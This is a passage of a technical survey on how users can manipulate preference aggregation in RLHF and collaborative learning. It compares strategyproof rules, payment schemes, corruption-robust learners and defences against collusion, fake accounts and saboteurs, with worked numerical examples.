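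Users here submit comparisons rather than weights, so user 1 has to express the false weights through their choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an honest user 1 would choose b over a about 56% of the time. To imitate the false weights, they have to choose b about 68% of the time, and nobody could identify any single choice as a lie.

MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to make the least satisfied user as well off as possible, fails in a similar way. If user 2 has weights (1/2, 1/2) and both users report honestly, the method picks *a*, which gives each user 1/2. If user 1 tells the same lie as before, *a* appears worthless to user 1, and the method picks *b* instead.

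Under Pessimistic Social Welfare, the training method discussed earlier, a user can also overstate a preference about a feature nobody else cares about and leave everyone else with nothing, while barely benefiting. This can happen only if the others' preferences are mild enough for one exaggerated report to outweigh them all, which isn't typical of a group of users.

Kleine Buening and colleagues define a lie as answering the way a person with different weights would. They exclude users who decide separately whether to lie about each comparison. Their definition may therefore not cover the attacker in Hillel and colleagues' experiment, who upvoted a chosen falsehood whenever it appeared.

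### The price of exact strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof RLHF method with k users achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. Collecting more comparisons doesn't raise this limit, because it applies even if the method estimates each user's reported preferences perfectly.

For example, suppose each of ten users has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and 0 to the others, and a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to everyone. The compromise gives an average reward of 0.99, while any user's favourite gives 0.1.

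Gibbard's theorem on rules that use chance shows that the only strategyproof ones are mixtures of dictatorships and duples, which are rules with two fixed outcomes. (The paper's proof sketch cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for duples, but its appendix correctly uses the theorem on rules that use chance.) A dictatorship picks one user's favourite. A duple could pick the compromise, but the designer has to choose its two outcomes before knowing what users want. If there are thousands of possible answers, the compromise will rarely be one of those two.

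In the worst case, a strategyproof method with 100 users may achieve only 1% of the best average. The loss is much smaller when users mostly agree. If no answer has a negative reward for anyone, random dictatorship always achieves at least 1/k of the best average, so the limit can't be lower.

The theorem applies to methods that must work for any set of answers and any preferences over them. Restricting what the policy can do makes better methods possible, just as restricting preferences to single-peaked ones makes the median strategyproof.

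### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights under which a user's observed choices are most probable. The method has five steps:

1. Compute the MLE of each user's weights from that user's comparisons.
2. Surround each estimate with a confidence region that very probably contains the weights behind the user's choices.
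3. Take one point from each user's region and compute the coordinate-wise median. Do this for every possible combination of points, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it would get under any of these medians. This is the "pessimistic" part.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The proof that honesty benefits users requires their rewards to be linear in known features, as in the example. It also requires the average features that different policies can produce to form a hyperrectangle, a box in any number of dimensions. This means the developer can, for instance, make answers more or less detailed without changing how cautious they are.

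If the method knew the users' weights exactly, it would set each feature to its maximum when the median weight is positive and to its minimum when the median weight is negative. With an odd number of users and no zero weights, this is a majority vote on each feature. A user who wants more detail gains nothing by asking for less, and a more extreme weight still counts as one vote.

In practice the method has to estimate the weights, so honesty is only approximately the best choice. A user with a mild preference for detail may have a confidence region that includes negative weights, and could exaggerate to make the preference clear. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a user gains at most

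constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

by lying. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per user, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The coverage term κ is large if the user's comparisons reveal little about features on which policies could differ. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound.

The constant can be large. It includes a factor of about 5 if rewards range from −1 to 1, and about 150 if they range from −5 to 5. The factor grows with the range because users nearly always choose an answer that is much better than the other, so their choices reveal little about exactly how much better it is.

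The coverage term also assumes that users can't influence which comparisons they see. This assumption is realistic for annotators who work through a fixed list, but chat users write their own prompts, so they partly determine what their comparisons can reveal.

### How good is the resulting policy?

The paper also bounds how far the method falls short of the best average reward:

constant × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

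where κ* measures how well users' comparisons cover the best policy. The first term shrinks as the number of users grows, but the second grows unless each user supplies many more comparisons. With ten times as many users, each user has to make roughly 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant.

Suppose there are 10 features and 100 users, and δ is 0.05. To reduce k × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) to 0.1, each user would have to make almost 18 million comparisons. The method may do much better than this bound, but only an experiment could show by how much, and the 2025 paper contains proofs but no experiments.

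The bound applies when users are honest or follow any strategy that is at least as good for them as every alternative, whatever other users do. Such a strategy never reverses the sign of a weight, though it may exaggerate its size. Exaggeration doesn't make the policy worse, but it gives the developer false data about how strongly users feel.

The first term depends on a lemma that the median of many users' weights approaches their mean. This is true of symmetric distributions but can fail for skewed ones. Suppose 60% of users gain 1 unit of reward from more humour and 40% lose 2 units. The median user wants more humour, which lowers the average reward by 0.2. Less humour would raise it by 0.2. Adding more users with the same mix of preferences doesn't fix this, so the claim that the method converges to the best policy needs an extra assumption about how preferences are distributed.

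The assumption about the box is even more restrictive. Answers a and b don't satisfy it, because the policies that mix them form a line segment along which more detail always means less caution. Suppose a third user with weights (3, 2) joins the two from the example. With honest reports, the median weights are (1, 1) and the method picks a. If user 1 reports (3, 0) instead, the median becomes (3, 1) and the method picks b, which user 1 prefers. The method is therefore manipulable here even if it uses the exact reported weights.

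When people disagree about chatbots, it is often over tradeoffs, such as whether an answer should leave out useful details because someone might misuse them. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover these cases.

### Voting on each pair of answers

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, take a different approach that works even when features trade off. They assume the system will face known questions, each with two possible answers, and that users' rewards are linear in the answers' features. The developer uses each user's reported weights to compute that user's vote on every question, then applies majority rule or a similar voting rule to each question separately.

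This is strategyproof because a user's total reward is the sum of their rewards from the individual questions. Honest weights produce the vote the user wants on every question, and exaggerated weights don't give them extra votes. In the three-user example, users 2 and 3 prefer a, so a wins by two votes to one whatever weights user 1 reports.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that one set of model weights can reproduce the effect of any such vote on users' average rewards, exactly or as closely as the developer likes. The same is true of random dictatorship, so the developer can deploy a single model that gives each user the same expected reward as the lottery would.

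The approach avoids the 1/k limit because each question has only two answers. But a language model can write practically unlimited answers to a prompt, so someone has to choose which two answers users vote on, and a compromise that isn't among them can't win. Majority voting also doesn't account for how strongly people feel, so it leads to the same mistake about humour as the median.

The paper doesn't cover estimating preferences from noisy comparisons, which Kleine Buening and colleagues address. It uses real human preferences, on topics such as kidney allocation and answers from language models, to illustrate how different methods affect welfare. These data can't show whether people would lie less under a strategyproof method.

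### When some comparisons are corrupt

Other researchers treat false comparisons as an attack. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a 2024 paper by Mandal and others in which an adversary can alter a fixed fraction of the dataset, including the answers and users' choices between them. In related work, the adversary can only reverse choices. The aim is to learn a good policy despite the false data, whatever the adversary's goal.

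In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), an adversary sees each honest choice before deciding whether to reverse it, and can reverse at most C choices. The learner knows C but not which choices were reversed. It sets each comparison's weight before the user chooses, so reversing that choice can't change its weight. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies corrupted feedback with several learning agents.

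To compare the guarantees, suppose 100 users make 100 comparisons each, and the corruption-robust learner allows for 1% of the 10,000 choices being false. The last column applies when the conditions for the Pessimistic Median of MLEs hold.

| What happens | Corruption-robust learner | Pessimistic Median of MLEs |
|---|---|---|
| One user lies in all 100 comparisons | Limits the damage, but the user may still gain | Leaves the user little to gain |
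| Every user changes 12 choices to exaggerate | No guarantee, since 12% of choices are false | Leaves each user little to gain |
| An intruder reverses one choice by each user | Limits the damage | No guarantee |

In the example, user 1 had to change about 12 of every 100 choices, choosing b 68% of the time instead of 56%. The corruption-robust learner could allow for 12% false choices instead of 1%, but its guarantee would be weaker.

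The Pessimistic Median of MLEs assumes that each user controls their own choices. Its guarantee concerns what users can gain by changing their own reports, so it doesn't cover an intruder who changes users' reports.

### Paying for honest feedback

In theory, payments can remove the conflict between honesty and average reward. The best-known scheme, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory, chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the loss their report causes to everyone else.

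In the two-user example, suppose the rewards are amounts of money. With honest reports, the mechanism picks a. User 1 pays nothing, because the mechanism would have picked a for user 2 alone. User 2 pays 1/4, because without user 2 the mechanism would have picked b, and user 1 would have been 1/4 better off. If user 1 lies to get b, they pay the 1/2 that user 2 loses. User 1 then keeps 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, which is less than the 1/2 they get by being honest.

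The mechanism achieves the best average reward and makes honesty the best choice. No method without payments can always do both. But the mechanism charges user 2 for giving honest feedback, and few people would pay to rate a chatbot's answers. It also gives more influence to people who can afford to pay more. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

Comparisons make payments harder to calculate because they show which answer a user prefers, but not how much money it is worth to them. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies this problem in resource allocation, not language model training. Its participants compare outcomes instead of stating exact costs.

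Other schemes pay users instead of charging them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older methods that can reward honest answers to subjective questions when nobody knows the correct answer. In output-agreement methods, for example, people earn money when their answers match. Such payments may be enough to make a bored annotator answer carefully, but a company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products would probably need a much larger payment to answer honestly.

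Auction designers have also tried to learn suitable rules from data. An and Du describe training a neural network to choose outcomes and payments, with a penalty for the most any participant could gain by lying. The training program has to search for the best lie, and if it misses that lie, the network can seem strategyproof when it isn't. Applying this method to preference feedback would carry the same risk.

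### Weighting users by their accuracy

In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) reward honest feedback with greater influence. They consider a navigation service that asks drivers how likely it is that one statement about traffic is true rather than another. The service trains a language model on a weighted average of their answers. Later, road sensor data reveal which statement was correct, and the service adjusts each driver's weight according to their accuracy.

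The drivers want as much influence as possible over time. If the service simply averages their reports, a driver who thinks a jam is 70% likely might report 100% to have more effect on the result. Scoring can remove this incentive. Under squared-error scoring, for example, a report of 70% has an expected error of 0.21 and a report of 100% has an expected error of 0.30, so exaggerating would reduce the driver's future influence.

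Hao and Duan prove that their method keeps drivers honest and that its total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T. Regret is the accuracy lost by not knowing from the start which driver is the most accurate. When the number of rounds quadruples, the bound on average regret per round halves. Even when everyone is honest, the median's total regret can grow in proportion to T, because it doesn't give more weight to accurate drivers. In experiments that fine-tuned language models on real datasets, Hao and Duan's method did better than the alternatives they tested.

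This approach works for questions whose answers someone can check later. A developer can't check whether a chatbot should be more cautious, so users can't earn influence by being right about it. Kleine Buening and colleagues also object that the approach assumes users want to influence the estimated rewards, whereas real users care about how the final model behaves.

### Do the choices reflect real preferences?

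All these methods for matters of taste assume that users have stable preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is often false, particularly for value judgments. People may answer without having an opinion, make up a preference on the spot, or interpret the same question differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined two RLHF datasets and found that annotators' inconsistencies tended to push results in one direction instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment about whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A strategyproof method can't correct this, because these annotators aren't lying. If a user's answer depends on how the developer words the question, it is also unclear which answer is honest.

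Kleine Buening and colleagues don't name any AI laboratory that uses their method or a similar one, though laboratories may use one without saying so publicly. Cai and Li report that major companies employ full-time annotators, whose work the companies can monitor, and that ChatGPT also collects choices from ordinary users. Cai and Li's filter for inattentive users might not catch user 1, who could look more attentive than an honest user by choosing b 68% of the time instead of 56%.

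## What if users collude, open fake accounts or want to do harm?

Strategyproofness removes a user's reason to lie if the user acts alone, has one account and wants the result to be close to their ideal. It also assumes that the user knows their honest answer without having to work to find it. Real users can break any of these assumptions. Byzantine robustness tolerates collusion and malice, but only from a minority of accounts.

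### Groups that lie together

A rule is group strategyproof if no group of users can coordinate their reports so that every member gets a better result than by reporting honestly. The median has this property when each user reports a single number and the number of users is odd. If a group's lies raise the median, at least one member whose ideal was at or below the old median must have reported a number above it, and the result is now further from that member's ideal. The same reasoning applies if the median falls.

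The median therefore also satisfies the strong form of group strategyproofness distinguished in *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms with Richer Action Spaces* (2020). As usually defined, this form also rules out lies that help some members of a group and hurt none.

Neither form rules out bribes. Suppose the five users who want filter settings of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 would each pay 1 euro to bring the result 1 unit closer to their ideal. If the user who wants 5 reports 6, the median rises from 5 to 6. That user loses 1 euro's worth, while the users who want 6 and 9 each gain 1 euro's worth. If those two each paid 75 cents for the lie, all three users would be better off than if everyone had reported honestly.

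With several numbers, users can gain by colluding without paying each other. For the three users who want violence and spam settings of (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the coordinate-wise median was (0, 0), which is 4 away from what the second and third users want. If those two both report (2, 2), the median becomes (2, 2), which is about 2.83 away from each of their ideals. The first user, who had exactly what they wanted, is now about 2.83 away as well.

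This is vote trading, which is possible only when there is more than one number to set. Each of the two colluding users gives up the setting where they already had their way in return for help with the other.

Sui and Boutilier (2015), in *Approximately Strategy-proof Mechanisms for (Constrained) Facility Location*, use a similar example to prove that there is no upper bound on what a group can gain under such rules. If all the ideals are ten times as far apart, the gain in distance is ten times as large. The same kind of trade works against every rule in the class that Jia characterised, because those rules treat each axis separately.

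Whether a group can gain by lying depends on the other users' positions. Sui and Boutilier tested their rules on electoral and geographic data and found that groups could seldom benefit from lying and gained little when they did. Members also have to find each other, agree on a result and trust each other to report it, which is easier for an organised campaign than for strangers.

### One person with many accounts

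A user can manipulate the median by opening fake accounts, even when each account reports only a single number. The table shows how the median changes if the user who wants 9 opens extra accounts that all report 9, while the other four users honestly report 2, 3, 5 and 6.

| Extra accounts | Total reports | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 |

With four extra accounts, this person controls five of the nine reports and can set the filter to any value. The definition of strategyproofness doesn't cover this, because it lets a user change a report but not add one. The robustness guarantee also fails, because this person's accounts are now the majority.

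If opinion is split, fake accounts can move the median a long way even when they make up far less than half of the reports. Suppose 5,001 users want a setting of 2 and 4,999 want 8. Three fake accounts that report 8 move the median from 2 to 8. If 10,000 users' preferred settings were instead spread evenly from 0 to 10, a hundred fake accounts reporting 10 would move the median only from 5 to about 5.05.

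Under some rules, users gain nothing by opening extra accounts. Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011), in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, call a rule false-name-proof if reporting honestly from one account is always at least as good for a user as any set of reports from any number of accounts. They determined which rules that choose a single number have this property, treat all accounts alike and are efficient. Like Moulin's rules, these take the median of the n reports and n − 1 phantom votes, but the phantom votes must all have the same value, which can't depend on the number of accounts.

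The earlier rule with every phantom at 4 is an example. It returns 4 unless all the reports are on the same side of 4, in which case it returns the report closest to 4. Only the lowest and highest reports matter, so copying a report has no effect.

*Characterization of False-name-proof Facility Location Mechanisms* (Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo) also shows that false-name-proof rules are always group strategyproof. The converse is false, because the ordinary median is group strategyproof but can be manipulated with fake accounts. *Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs* (Nehama, Todo and Yokoo, 2019) gives an efficient rule for options arranged in certain networks instead of along a line. This rule resists lies, abstention and fake accounts, by both individuals and groups.

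The rule for a single number ignores how many users hold each opinion. If 99 users want 9 and one wants 0, it still returns 4. It therefore isn't Byzantine-robust, since a robust rule that allows for one attacker has to return 9 when the other 99 users agree on it. A learner that gives an opinion more weight when more accounts hold it needs some other defence against fake accounts.

A system can require proof of identity, as with signed data, or tie voting weight to something that is expensive to multiply. Blockchains, which are shared ledgers without a central owner, often use computing power or a deposit of money. A person then gains no weight by splitting a deposit among a thousand accounts, but rich users get more weight than poor ones. This inequality is easier to accept for a ledger than for content moderation decisions.

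### Users who want others to have a worse model

Proof of identity does not stop sabotage by the competing firms in Dorner and colleagues' model, which gain when their rivals' models get worse. As in the earlier example, a firm can add random noise or a bias to its report and then correct its own copy of the average. It can also protect itself from its rivals' distortions by giving more weight to its own data and less to the shared average.

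This protection doesn't restore honest reporting. As long as a firm gives the shared average any weight, its rivals gain by distorting their reports further. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no equilibrium in which all the distortions are finite. If firms can't distort beyond a fixed limit, they all distort up to that limit, but the average of many firms' reports is still useful.

Their remedy is a payment. Each firm pays C times the squared distance between its report and the average report, and receives an equal share of what each of the others pays. To see why this works, suppose one of N firms adds x to its report. The average moves by x / N, which is all that its rivals suffer. The firm's own distance from the average grows by (N − 1) times as much. Honesty is an equilibrium if

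C > 1 / ((N − 1)² − 1)

which is 1/15 for five firms. Take C = 0.1 and the earlier example, in which the true value is 5 and the firms' estimates are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9.

| Report from the firm with estimate 9 | Rivals' squared error | Net payment by this firm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (honest) | 0 | 1.25 |
| 29 | 16 | 37.25 |

The lie gains the firm 16 and costs it 36. But an honest firm also pays 1.25, just because its data was unusual. Dorner and colleagues warn that a firm that expects to be an outlier may stay away, even though its data could be the most useful to the others. They recommend the scheme for firms, not individuals.

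A second version needs no money, because the server instead adds noise to the average it sends back, and adds more for firms whose reports look suspicious. Dorner and colleagues later found a gap in the proof during an attempt to have a language model translate it into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The gap was that noise doesn't hurt a firm that ignores the server's answer, so nothing deters it from ruining the average. The theorem now assumes that every firm relies on the shared result at least a little, which excludes pure saboteurs.

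For training over many rounds, they prove that large enough payments keep distortions as small as the designer likes, provided the training objective has a single well-behaved minimum and firms only add random noise. They also simulated more realistic training on handwriting and tweets, in which three users contributed gradients at each step and a third of all users added noise. Without payments, users gained by adding noise. With large enough payments, they did best by adding almost none. In the handwriting test, 90% of honest users paid less than 0.006 in total, while heavy noise raised the model's error measure by 0.042.

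Switching from the mean to the median reduced the effect of a given amount of noise. But users could do as much damage as before by adding more noise, so they still had a motive to add it. The payments removed that motive under the median too. The simulation measured which behaviour would be profitable, not how real firms would behave.

When users pay according to their distance from the average, a large enough group can reduce what each member pays by moving the average towards its own false reports. Dorner and colleagues expect their scheme to withstand small groups but haven't proved it.

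### Users who invent data to save effort

Some users want an accurate shared model but would rather not do the work. Suppose four hospitals want to estimate the average of some measurement. Each reading costs 0.01 and has a variance of 100, and each hospital wants to minimise its expected squared error plus its costs. A hospital working alone does best with 100 readings, which give an error of 1 and cost 1. If all four take 50 readings and share them, each has an error of 0.5 and a cost of 0.5, so each hospital's total falls from 2 to 1.

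But a hospital that takes no readings and uses the other 150 has an error of 0.67 and no costs, which is better still. The server could refuse to share results with anyone who sends fewer than 50 readings. The hospital can then make up 50 numbers and, if it knows how the server combines the data, remove their effect from the average it gets back. If the invented numbers are too high by 4 on average, the other three hospitals have an error of about 1.4 and a total, including costs, of about 1.9, which is only slightly better than they would have done alone.

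Comparing each user's data with everyone else's can discourage this. Chen and others worked out how in 2023 for users who have equal costs and all sample from one source. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to users who have different costs and need several averages. It allows users to invent, alter or withhold data in almost any way, including ways that depend on the data they collected, whereas Dorner and colleagues allow a narrower set of distortions.

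When some users can collect data more cheaply than others, saving money conflicts with catching fabrication. The cheapest plan has the user with the lowest costs collect nearly everything, but then the server has nothing to compare that user's data with. That user may also be worse off than if they had worked alone. Clinton and colleagues therefore have some higher-cost users collect data too. In the worst case, this makes the total of everyone's errors and costs larger than under the best plan that leaves nobody worse off than working alone, and the ratio between the two totals grows with the square root of the number of users. They prove that no method can avoid this in general.

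They also prove that no worthwhile method can make honest contribution a user's best choice regardless of what the others do. Honesty is only an equilibrium, so a user can count on it being their best choice only if the others are honest too. This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness, and it leaves open what happens when a few of the others are malicious.

### Self-interested and malicious users together

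In 2005, Aiyer and colleagues proposed a model of such mixed groups for services that many independently owned computers run together. In their Byzantine-altruistic-rational (BAR) model, Byzantine participants may do anything, altruistic ones follow the rules even when they would gain by breaking them, and rational ones follow the rules only when it benefits them. A designer using this model assumes a limit on the number of Byzantine participants but needn't assume that anyone else is altruistic.

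Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, apply a similar division to people who check work recorded on a blockchain, for example by verifying whether somebody trained a model as claimed. Nobody can look up the right answer, so the system pays each checker according to how their report compares with the others'. If nearly all the work is valid, a lazy checker could always report "valid" without looking. The system therefore plants some items with known marks for checkers to find.

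Zhao and colleagues require honesty to remain each user's best choice whatever a limited number of malicious users do, as long as everyone else is honest. A user should have no regrets about being honest even after learning what the malicious users did. Their method achieves this with a safety margin:

1. When everyone else is honest, an honest user expects to gain at least δ, and a user who lies or skips the work expects to lose at least δ.
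2. A user's payment is the average of n − 1 comparisons, one with each other user, and no comparison can pay or cost more than N.
3. One malicious user can therefore change another user's expected payment by at most 2N / (n − 1).
4. Honesty remains the best choice with up to δ(n − 1) / 2N malicious users.

With 101 users, a margin of 1 and a limit of 5 per comparison, this allows 10 malicious users. Colluding users count towards the same limit, provided they don't pool what they have seen. The malicious users also can't see other people's reports, unlike the attackers in most work on Byzantine learning. Zhao and colleagues treat a fake account as one more malicious user, and they leave how to combine the reports into a decision for later work. Their theorem therefore protects users' incentive to report truthfully but doesn't guarantee the accuracy of a trained model.

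*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* makes a similar calculation for users who label data. A user's average payment per item is the rate at which they agree with another user, minus the rate at which the two would agree by chance. Suppose there are two equally common labels and honest users are right 90% of the time. Two honest users agree on 82% of items, so each earns 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. An honest user agrees with a malicious user who reverses every label on 18% of items, and so earns 0.18 − 0.5 = −0.32. If a share λ of the other users is malicious, an honest user earns 0.32 × (1 − 2λ) on average. This is 0.19 when a fifth are malicious and 0 when half are. When more than half are malicious, a user earns more by reversing the labels than by reporting them honestly.

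A strategyproof rule needs no such limit, because its guarantee holds whatever the other users report. In the simplest case, where each user reports a single number, the median handles both strategic users and saboteurs, as long as the saboteurs are a minority.

### Can strategyproofness supply the honest majority?

Robust methods need most users to be honest but offer no reason why they would be. Zhao and colleagues suggest that incentives can provide one. If honesty is in everyone's interest, self-interested users will be honest, and the robust method will have to handle only the malicious ones.

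Strategyproofness produces more honest reports only if users were lying for gain. Suppose 30 of 100 users are always honest, 60 lie only if they gain by it, and 10 are saboteurs. If the learner rewards lying, it may get only 30 honest reports, too few for a robust method that needs an honest majority. A strategyproof learner could get 90, because the 60 would have no reason to lie. But if the 60 are careless or confused users, or fake accounts, removing the reward for lying still leaves only 30 honest reports.

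Even self-interested users may not report honestly under a strategyproof rule. Strategyproofness guarantees only that honesty is at least as good for the user as lying. On a large platform, one report seldom changes the median, so users have no reason either to lie or to report carefully. In Puppe and Rollmann's laboratory experiment, many participants misreported under the median rule even when they couldn't gain by it.

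Some learning methods work even when most users are dishonest. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the server judges users' updates against a small, trustworthy dataset of its own. The method needs only one honest user besides the server, and the server needn't know how many users are malicious. This is promising for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, where the server can obtain correct labels. For questions of taste, the trusted dataset would have to contain somebody's preferences, and users who disagreed with those preferences would have a reason to hide their disagreement.

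Like MultiKrum, any filter that excludes users based on their reports can create this kind of motive, even when the rule applied afterwards is strategyproof. Suppose a platform guards against saboteurs by first discarding every report more than 3 away from the median. It then takes the median of the remaining reports, or the lower of the two middle reports if their number is even. Four of the five users report 2, 3, 5 and 6.

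| Report from the user who wants 9 | Reports that pass the filter | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (honest) | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 | 5 |

The user gains by pretending to be more moderate, although neither version of the median would reward this lie without the filter.

The platform can avoid this by deciding whose reports to accept without looking at any of them, for example by checking identities. The median of the accepted reports is then still strategyproof, and it limits what a minority of saboteurs with genuine accounts can do.
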